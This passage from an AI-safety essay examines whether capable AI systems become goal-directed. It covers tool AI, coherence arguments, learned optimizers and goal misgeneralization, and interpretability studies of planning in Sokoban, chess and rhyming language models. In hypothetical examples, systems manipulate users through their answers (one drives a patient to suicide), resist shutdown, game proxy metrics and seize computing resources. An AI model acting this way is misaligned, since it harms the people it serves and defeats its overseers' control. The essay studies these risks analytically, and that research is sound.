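where g is the travel time from the start to that junction and h is an estimate of the time still to go. The program always continues from the junction with the lowest score, so it can ignore most of the map. To save more time, programmers can multiply h by some number w greater than 1. The program then usually finishes sooner but may miss the best route. As long as h is never an overestimate, the route it finds takes at most w times as long as the best one. What a planner recommends therefore depends on its search method as well as on its goal.

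Harder problems often lack a good h, the estimate of how far a position is from a solution. A computer can check any proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube exactly, but nobody has a perfect measure of the distance between two positions. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He concluded that a machine that outperformed humanity at such problems would need to do original computer science and write its own code. Besides this search, Karnofsky's sketch relied on three other parts, which would understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, and explain the chosen plan. Yudkowsky called these parts "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work.

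Yudkowsky has remarked that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. A* search, which can find routes on a map, chooses what to compute next by comparing scores. Those scores only rank junctions on the map, so directing a computation doesn't always require a goal in the outside world. This is less clear when thinking includes designing experiments and running new programs, because those actions have side effects, and a search that can choose among them might also find that more computing power leads to better answers.

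The explanation step also creates a problem. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planning machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users couldn't verify that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen answers taken on trust, they would ask for plans they can understand, and the designers would add this requirement to the score. To meet it, the machine would have to predict how people react to its explanations.

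Yudkowsky retells a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it replies that he is certain to die of it soon. He despairs and takes his own life, which removes the disease at no cost. A machine that chose its answer for this effect would be an agent, like the map program that falsely reports ice on the scenic road.

Designers could keep people's reactions out of the score, but then nobody could check the resulting plans. A user who carries out such plans on trust gives the search about as much influence over the world as an agent would have, so a tool can be dangerous without having goals. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's proposal, but it doesn't make a capable tool impossible, and Yudkowsky didn't claim otherwise in his reply. He allowed that tool AI "might be the right suggestion" but denied that it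 was obviously right or as simple as it sounded.

### Money pumps

Another argument for the necessity claim is that a capable system presumably won't waste resources, and that it needs consistent preferences to avoid doing so. According to this argument, anything with consistent preferences maximises a utility function, which sounds a lot like pursuing a goal.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky introduces the argument with pizza toppings. Suppose a diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent to swap any topping for one he prefers. He starts with onion and pays the waiter a cent to swap it for mushroom, another to swap the mushroom for pineapple, and a third to swap the pineapple for onion. He now has the pizza he started with and three cents less, and the waiter can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call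 a money pump.

A similar trick, called a Dutch book, works on people with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

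A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles links consistent preferences to utility under four conditions. Completeness means that, given any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the diner's. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others doesn't change the preference between them. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

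A chooser satisfies all four conditions exactly when there is a function u such that they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility:

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here the gamble yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on.

The theorem provides a compact way to describe choices. Listing every choice between two of 500 outcomes would take 124,750 entries. A utility function needs only 500 numbers, and it also covers gambles. But the theorem doesn't limit which outcomes get the high numbers.

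### Whether consistency implies a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that maximising a utility function is not enough to make a system goal-directed. Ronny Fernandez summarises Shah's reasoning in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, writing that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

Shah's point depends on what we count as an outcome. If an outcome is the topping on the pizza at a given moment, the diner's swaps are senseless. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also allows outcomes to be entire histories. If we assign utility 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other, any behaviour perfectly maximises utility, including that of a robot that only twitches or the program that always prints "7". A tourist on a sightseeing bus pays to end up where she started, and nobody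 calls her irrational, because she enjoys the ride. The diner may likewise enjoy swapping pizzas, and the waiter couldn't tell. Karnofsky made a related concession in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* when he allowed that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps.

A machine that predicted everything with certainty would never face a gamble, so Independence and Continuity would no longer matter, and consistency would require little more than a ranking of outcomes. Whether the machine would resist being switched off depends on which outcomes it ranks highest, so we couldn't infer resistance from its consistency alone.

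In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley criticises an earlier step of the argument. He quotes several writers who claim that, according to known theorems, a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources, and he argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result isn't about waste. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they restrict only a person's beliefs, not their preferences. To support the claim, a theorem would have to show that anyone whose preferences can't be represented by expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the person cares about and worse in none.

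Incomplete preferences are Thornley's main counterexample. Suppose a musician prefers a violin with a case to a violin without one, but has no preference between either of them and a piano. She is not exactly indifferent between the bare violin and the piano, because then adding a case would make her prefer the violin. A trader might get her to swap the violin and case for the piano, and then the piano for the bare violin, so that she loses the case and gets nothing in return. She can prevent this by never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the violin with its case, she refuses the bare violin. She avoids the loss even though no utility function represents her preferences.

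The rule does leave her with fewer options after each trade, so over time her behaviour may resemble that of someone with complete preferences. Even so, it shows that an agent can avoid waste without maximising expected utility. This could matter for safety, because a system with no preference between being switched off today and tomorrow might have no reason to spend resources on delaying the shutdown.

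A better defence of the coherence argument is that systems come under pressure to become consistent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) describes several sources of this pressure. A system may reform its own preferences when it sees that they leave it worse off. The people or processes that create systems may favour the more consistent ones, and consistent systems may have an advantage when they compete with others.

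For example, suppose developers train a warehouse robot by rewarding it for each parcel it delivers. Versions that carry parcels in circles deliver fewer of them, so training removes the habit, even though some utility function over histories ranks carrying parcels in circles above everything else. Shah's observation is still true, but it doesn't describe the robots this training is likely to produce.

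The robot becomes more goal-directed because its developers reward results. Training that rewarded a particular sequence of movements, whatever happened to the parcels, could produce an equally consistent robot that didn't aim to deliver them. Grace's defence therefore supports the tendency claim only with a premise about what developers train systems to do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goals. Evidence for the pressure in current models is mixed, since larger models' preferences look more coherent on Mazeika and colleagues' test but not on Ajavi and colleagues'.

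Fernandez considers Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity may connect the two. A utility function that just lists a robot's every twitch is as long as the list and predicts nothing new, while the assumption that a chess program is trying to win is short and helps predict its next moves. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't guarantee a short utility function, so we have to test whether a short one predicts a given system's behavior.

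### What a capable agent has to know

Other theorists try to derive a system's structure from its competence. Researchers often call these results selection theorems, because they concern what selecting for good performance will produce. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment.

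In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states. The system sees the current state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability. The system can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

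Regret measures how far the system falls short of the best possible one. Richens and colleagues express it as a failure rate, δ:

P(system achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible system achieves it).

If the best possible robot could repair a machine 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies to systems that stay within this bound for all goals up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small subset of them. For a transition with true probability P, an observer who sees how the system acts on different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited by

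|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 reveals the probability to within about 0.1 at depth 51 and about 0.01 at depth 5,001. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one at depth 50,001 still reveals it to within 0.01.

The proof gives the system a series of choices. Suppose a robot pulls at a sticky drawer that opens with probability p, then closes it and tries again. Its goal is for the drawer to open either at most r times in 20 pulls or more than r times. The robot must commit to one of these alternatives with its first action, so an observer can see which it picked.

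When r is 0, "more than r" is the better choice unless the drawer hardly ever opens. When r is 20, only "at most r" is possible. A perfect robot switches from one to the other at the median number of openings, so if it switches at r = 6, p must be close to 6/20, or 0.3. A robot with some regret may switch a little early or late. If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.4, it could switch at 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. More pulls make the estimate more precise, and repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the entire world model.

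Systems that pursue only immediate results are an exception. To have the best chance of opening the drawer on its next move, a robot needs to know that pulling works better than pushing, but not how often pulling works. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of such a system.

They also tested a version of their method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals of every depth. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the model improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

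*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that act partly at random and can't fully see their environment. For random behaviour, δ has to be below one half. Otherwise a robot could choose between the two alternatives by coin toss every time and stay within the bound, and its choices would reveal nothing about the drawer.

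Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the system doesn't act at random. We could ask the robot to choose between the drawer opening on the next pull and the drawer staying shut for several pulls in a row. If a perfect robot chooses three failures in a row over one success, but one success over four failures in a row, we can infer that p lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

In the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the real state of the environment, so a robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. For the goals in this proof, it can move at random after its first action and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if slow success counted for less.

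### From knowledge to goals

Richens and colleagues start with a system that pursues whatever goal it receives and show that it must have knowledge. They don't show the converse, that a system with knowledge must pursue goals, so these theorems don't support the necessity claim. Their method needs both the system's behaviour and its goal to recover its world model. They contrast this with planning, which derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives the goal from behaviour and a world model.

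A system can have a world model without being an agent. A file listing the probability of every transition in the environment is a perfect world model, but it doesn't act. A weather program can predict a storm without trying to cause or prevent it. Richens and colleagues mention proposals to avoid the dangers of agents by building passive oracles, which they describe as "essentially world models".

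An accurate world model makes an agent easier to build. With enough computation, someone could use the model to work out good behaviour for any well-defined goal without gathering more data about the environment. Anyone who wants a capable predictor to remain a tool therefore has to worry that someone might later add a goal and a planning procedure. This is a reason to control what people add to the predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor already has a goal.

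### The lookup table

Even for a system that does pursue goals, the theorems show less about its inner workings than the phrase "contain world models" might suggest. A table could control the bridge-building robot, with each row listing a goal, everything that has happened so far, and the action to take next. If the entries are good, the robot will cope with late steel and floods. In Soares's behavioural sense, it wants to finish the bridge, and if it can achieve enough other goals, an observer can extract a world model from its choices. But while it works, the robot only finds the right row and carries out the action. It doesn't predict or compare anything, because whoever filled in the table has already done the planning.

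Richens and colleagues' method uses only a system's choices, so it would give the same result for this robot and for one that planned every action as it went along. They say they prove that a world model is encoded in the system's behaviour, but not that the system uses it to plan. Cifuentes also treats the system as a black box, so his extension doesn't distinguish the two robots either.

The difference matters when something happens that the robots' past behaviour doesn't cover. A robot that plans towards a finished bridge could work out that a person reaching for the off switch might stop it from finishing. The table-driven robot does whatever the relevant row contains. We can't infer what that row contains from how well the robot builds bridges, since someone could fill in every construction row perfectly and still write "stop" beside every shutdown request.

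Nobody could build a table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations in a realistic task. If a robot can observe ten different things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences over just 20 steps, far more than the number of weights in any existing network. A network that does well across such a task must therefore use a more general method. It may be a learned optimizer, meaning a trained network that searches among options by some internal criterion, or it may rely on a large collection of rules of thumb that happen to work together. To find out which, researchers have to examine the computation inside the network or test it in situations where the two methods would produce different behaviour.

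## How planning can develop inside a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training might produce a learned optimizer instead of a collection of stored rules. Training is a search in which an algorithm keeps adjusting the network's weights towards a better score. It might arrive at a network that runs its own search whenever someone uses it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below".

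Their definition depends on a system's internal structure, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap. By the same test, the table-driven bridge-building robot isn't an optimizer either.

### Why training might produce a search

Suppose developers train a network to find its way through one very long maze. The network could store every turn, or it could store a procedure for solving any maze, which might take up less room. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so Hubinger and colleagues thought that training on even a single maze could produce a network able to solve any maze.

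Variety should strengthen this effect, and they sketched why with a small model. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N kinds of task, each of which needs different behaviour. Building a search that supplies x bits while the network runs costs f(x) of the training bits. Training spreads the remainder over the N tasks, but the search can apply all its x bits to whichever task comes up. Each task therefore gets

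(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this largest. To see how the model behaves, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two kinds of task, the best x is 1, so the search supplies 1 bit out of 50.5 and stored rules supply the rest. With ten kinds, the best x is 5, and the search supplies 5 bits out of 12.5. With twenty kinds, training does best to spend everything on the search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, such as assuming that a search costs the same to build however varied the tasks are.

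The network's design also affects whether planning develops. The network must be large enough to carry out a search, but a compact procedure like search is more useful in training when the network is too small to store all the rules a task would otherwise require. A network that can save intermediate results and use them at the next step also has more time to finish a search.

Other conditions favour stored rules. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which makes it more efficient to work out good rules in advance. A penalty on running time also favours stored rules. Training proceeds by small improvements, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none, so training might never reach a complete one. If programmers build in a search algorithm, there is less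 to gain from learning another.

### A criterion nobody chose

A search needs some criterion for comparing options. Developers choose the training objective, but training scores only the network's behaviour, not the criterion that produced it. The network can therefore score well using any criterion that leads to good behaviour during training.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent searching for doors and one searching for red things would get identical scores in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, the second agent would skilfully navigate to the red object instead of a door.

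Training may even favour the wrong criterion when it is easier to apply. A child who cared only about leaving descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who cares about pain can avoid stubbing a toe without this reasoning. A robot vacuum might come to count how often it sweeps a dusty floor, which works well until it learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

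In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed a real case of this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored the coin and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

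CoinRun shows that training can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong target. The agent may not have been searching, though, because a few reflexes, such as running right and jumping over gaps, could produce the same behaviour. Researchers have to look inside the network to find a learned optimizer.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a network design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. The network carries numbers over from one step to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. It is trained with rewards for progress on the puzzle and has no built-in planner or model of how boxes move.

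In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read plans from such a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, yet these probes did far better than probes given only the board. The network, not the probe, must therefore have computed most of each prediction.

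Put together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some levels, the decoded plan began with an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its plans became more accurate.

They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and added numbers to the activations that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. The agent took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the layer. In another 200 levels, where a box could be pushed along two routes, the same method worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases. Adding random numbers of similar size worked in at most about a third of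 cases on average. So this network acts on the plan decoded from it, whereas Arghal and colleagues could not establish that a language model acts on the map they decoded from it.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar plan in a network of the same design. A probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network tended to pace back and forth before committing to a course of action, and its plan changed 60% faster while it paced. Making the network wait six extra steps at the start raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

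Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once and compared them. Waiting was also no more helpful on levels where A* search, the method that mapping programs use, has to examine more positions.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described the mechanism much more precisely in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels store paths. A channel is a grid with one number for each square. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. Certain weights extend each path a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along a path and erase it, so another can grow. If two good routes remain, the one with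 the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Wiping what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The researchers also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 board. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

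Taufeeque and colleagues now claim that the network is a learned optimizer and that its internal criterion differs slightly from the training objective. Training deducts 0.1 points per step, so longer routes should be rated lower, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because that route connects first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

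There is strong evidence that this network plans, but whether it counts as a learned optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the definition. It builds partial paths, drops the ones that fail and chooses among the rest, which is much of what a search does. But Hubinger and colleagues required the criterion for choosing to be "explicitly represented within the system", and here it is spread across weights that start paths at targets and cut them off at walls.

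One researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, is an author of all three studies, so an outside check would be useful. Du and Chung (2026) provide a partial one in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a trained Sokoban network to a team of AI research agents without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, but not the search from both ends. Chung co-wrote the original study, and the models behind the agents may have seen it in their training data. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole result, however, because other research systems using the same models recovered less than 20% of the findings.

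### Look-ahead and habit in chess

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a network able to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a search itself. Researchers can test this with Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with a hand-written search. The network alone, which processes the board once and gives each legal move a probability, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

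*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. A probe predicted the player's second move from the network's activations for the puzzle's starting position with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

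To check whether the network used this information, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square at a time into the original run. Replacing the activations for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, it was equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

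Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network that planning can emerge without a planner. Its developers trained it to predict which moves a hand-written search would favour, so it learned from the results of planning.

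The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played had it stopped at each layer. They found thousands of puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but ranked a different move first by the end. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, and disrupting the look-ahead made the right first move less likely.

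In 87.3% of the puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network favored safe moves, which is sensible in most positions. When they altered its activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Leela's training objective favored the right moves in these puzzles, so it does not explain the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates the network's training targets, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it rated the player's chances higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The network therefore computes a plan and a measure of success, but neither fully controls which move it chooses.

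These results partly support a rival view, that trained networks are mainly large collections of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that networks can do arithmetic by combining many heuristics instead of using a general method. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier evidence that networks of this broad type tend to add up the results of many short computations. In one of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Leela's early layers favoured captures, later ones favoured checks, and the final layer chose the winning sacrifice.

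However, heuristics alone can't easily explain why changing the path stored in a Sokoban agent's network makes the agent walk the new path. Networks can evidently learn both heuristics and search, and their behaviour depends on how the two combine. For the tendency claim, this means that finding search inside a network doesn't establish that the network will reliably act on it.

### Choosing the rhyme first

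Planning inside language models bears more directly on the tendency claim than planning inside Sokoban or chess networks, because language models do many things and those networks do only one each. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's activations at the line break represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

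Researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They distinguish forward planning, in which the model represents a rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which that representation shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

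The evidence for forward planning is the stronger of the two. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme features (patterns of activation that stand for a rhyme sound) at the end of the first line, which changed the final rhyme in models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The words in between also changed, but they contributed little to the new rhyme. When the features were changed, the new rhyme was just as likely after the original words as after the altered ones. When the features were left alone, the altered words still led to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. If the models had chosen these words carefully to set up the rhyme, the rhyme should have depended on them more.

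*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) failed to reproduce the original result in small open-weight models. An intervention at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but its effect faded before the end of the line. The paper also notes that Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of their poems.

Size may explain the failure, since the models were probably hundreds of times smaller than Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, information about the rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. Alternatively, the small models may store plans in a form that the method can't detect, or choose the rhyme only when they reach it. *Planning or Improvisation?* describes the original result as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Its own result is harder to reconcile with *What's the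 plan?*, which reports planning even in small models, though the two studies used different tests.

Rhyme is also unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for other subjects, including computer code and cooking, where the same method might locate a plan, and found none. Rhymes are so common in training text that models develop separate features for their sounds, and researchers can find and alter those features. Models may well plan in other areas too, but this method can't show whether they do.

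### From a plan to a lasting goal

In all these cases, the planning happens within a single task. The form of the tendency claim that worries safety researchers requires an objective that persists when the task changes.

The Sokoban network has coped with extra boxes, walls that appear partway through a level, and much larger boards, but its task was the same in every case. Its paths begin at boxes and targets because its weights respond to them, and there is no obvious way to find out what it would pursue in a different setting. The network is also small, with only about 1.3 million weights. Bush and colleagues say it remains unanswered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

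When a language model writes a couplet, the first line sets its target, and the next couplet sets a different one. A more capable planner could work the same way, taking a target from each request and dropping it afterwards. Its weights would then contain a method for reaching targets but no lasting target.

To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would have to find one criterion that helps select its outputs across unrelated tasks, and show that altering this criterion changes the model's behaviour in all of them. The studies of Sokoban, chess and rhyme don't attempt this. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that their Sokoban network is a learned optimizer, but they say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a search would come with a coherent objective, but noted that search might be neither necessary nor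 sufficient for one.

The dangerous case would be a network that plans like the Sokoban network, pursues a goal as mistaken as the CoinRun agent's, and does both in any task it is given. Each part is plausible on its own. Researchers haven't found such a network in these studies, but that is weak reassurance, because today's methods can identify plans only in small networks or in special cases like rhyme.

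### Keeping unwanted planning out

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could make learned optimizers less likely by building many narrow systems instead of one general system. The Sokoban results make this look less promising for preventing planning, since training on one narrow game was enough to produce it. Narrow training could still limit what the plans are about, because a network trained only on Sokoban has had no chance to learn about bank accounts or off switches.

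Giving a network less time or memory to plan with should also make it less likely to develop planning, though it would perform somewhat worse. But any optimizer that still develops could have worse goals, because a network short of time gains more from crude substitutes for the training objective. Developers of reasoning models have done the opposite, letting their models compute for longer before they answer.

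Developers could also write the search in ordinary code and train the network only to predict how well each option would score on the training objective. They would then know where the search is and could directly train the criterion it uses to choose. They still couldn't be sure that the network had learned the right criterion, because predictions that are accurate in training can be wrong in new situations, as with the red doors.

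Developers might instead inspect networks during training and reject any that contain a search with the wrong target. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered this out of reach. The Sokoban work is a real advance, but the researchers went through every channel of a very small network by hand, and some channels still have no clear interpretation. The forgotten chess puzzles also show that an inspector could read a network's plan correctly and still predict the wrong move.

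## Whether a system trained only to predict becomes an agent

Pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts existing text, not on what its predictions cause. A model trained this way might still become an agent, either by copying the agency of the people who wrote the text or by learning that its predictions affect the events they describe.

### Copying people who want things

To predict what people write, a model has to work out what they want. Suppose the training text includes emails between a landlord and a tenant who owes three months' rent. A landlord who wants the money will write a different next email from one who wants the flat back, so a model will predict better if it can tell from the earlier emails which he wants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that what people write also depends on their surroundings, so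 a strong model has to represent more than the author. The paper compares the procedure that collects training text to a camera. To predict well what the camera will show, the model needs some knowledge of the world in front of the camera.

In 2022, a writer known as Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed thinking of a model trained only to predict as a simulator. The laws of physics govern what an ambitious person does but have no ambitions themselves. Similarly, a language model can continue a story about a smuggler and the customs officer hunting him without wanting either to succeed. It writes the smuggler's arrest if that is the most likely continuation, and neither character persists after the scene ends. Janus also proposed that such a model can simulate characters with any aims and any level of skill within the model's own capability. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and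 colleagues similarly described a chatbot as a model playing a role.

Pretraining also does not reward the network for protecting its characters or for influencing what people ask it. The network never generates text during pretraining, so such influence could not have improved its score.

Gwern, the essayist who expects economic pressure to turn tools into agents, thinks this underrates the agency the models already have. He regards predicting text written by agents as a form of behavioural cloning, in which a system learns to act by copying records of what others did. He points out that language models write plans even when nobody asks for one, and that they can usefully control robots without further training. In June 2020, it took only a few weeks for someone to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. A sceptic replied that he saw no drive in these models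 to change the world, since they respond to a prompt and then stop.

Gwern's examples show that a pretrained model plus a scaffold can behave like an agent, and the simulator view also allows for this. The two views differ on whether the aims belong to the network or only to the character the network simulates.

Imitation can produce a goal-directed character without producing a goal that lasts from one prompt to the next. For example, a model trained on a salesman's emails writes flattering ones because he did, and he did because flattery sold things. The model copies the result of his choice without making the choice. If flattery stops working, he will notice the falling sales and try something else. The model will change course only if the failures appear in its input and its training has taught it how salesmen respond to failure. A capable model has been trained on plenty of such text,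 so within one long exchange it may adapt about as well as he would. But in the next exchange it may be writing on the customer's behalf, and nothing in its training would make it keep pursuing sales.

### Why copying people might be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, because a good imitation of a person should be about as dangerous as a person. No human has ever gained complete control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation and easy to tell from a real person, so training a system to be indistinguishable from people pushes it away from that outcome. Reinforcement learning instead pushes a system to be as competent as possible. Cohen and Hutter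 want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

Much of their paper responds to people who think an imitator would be dangerous anyway, usually because they expect some part of the network to pursue a goal of its own. One such argument extends Yudkowsky's point that thinking requires goals. According to this argument, the part of the network that chooses what to compute next has the goal of predicting accurately, and it could do that better if it controlled all the world's computers.

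Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the network would need beliefs about the effects of its choices, and that there are two candidates. The simpler belief is that a choice affects only the current computation, which ends when the network outputs its prediction. The other is that a choice also affects a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because computers are built to keep a calculation from disturbing its surroundings. The network should end up with the simpler belief, and a system that holds it has no reason to try to influence anything outside the computation.

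This answer is fairly convincing for pretraining on a fixed collection of text. It is weaker once developers connect the model to the world and train it on what happens next, because its choices then have visible effects outside the computation.

Yudkowsky has also argued that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but they point out that a planning routine needs to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. An imitator predicting a factory manager might use this routine to work out which emails would get computers made. It would then use the resulting list of emails to predict the manager's next words, but no computers would get made because nothing would send the emails.

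David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised a different worry in 2019. An imitator trained on human examples might learn to "achieve this as well as possible" rather than "achieve this as a person would", because the first is often a shorter description. Cohen and Hutter answer that even people who try very hard don't behave optimally in the relevant sense. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't take over the world to make sure it gets published. An imitator capable of taking over the world should also be able to notice this difference.

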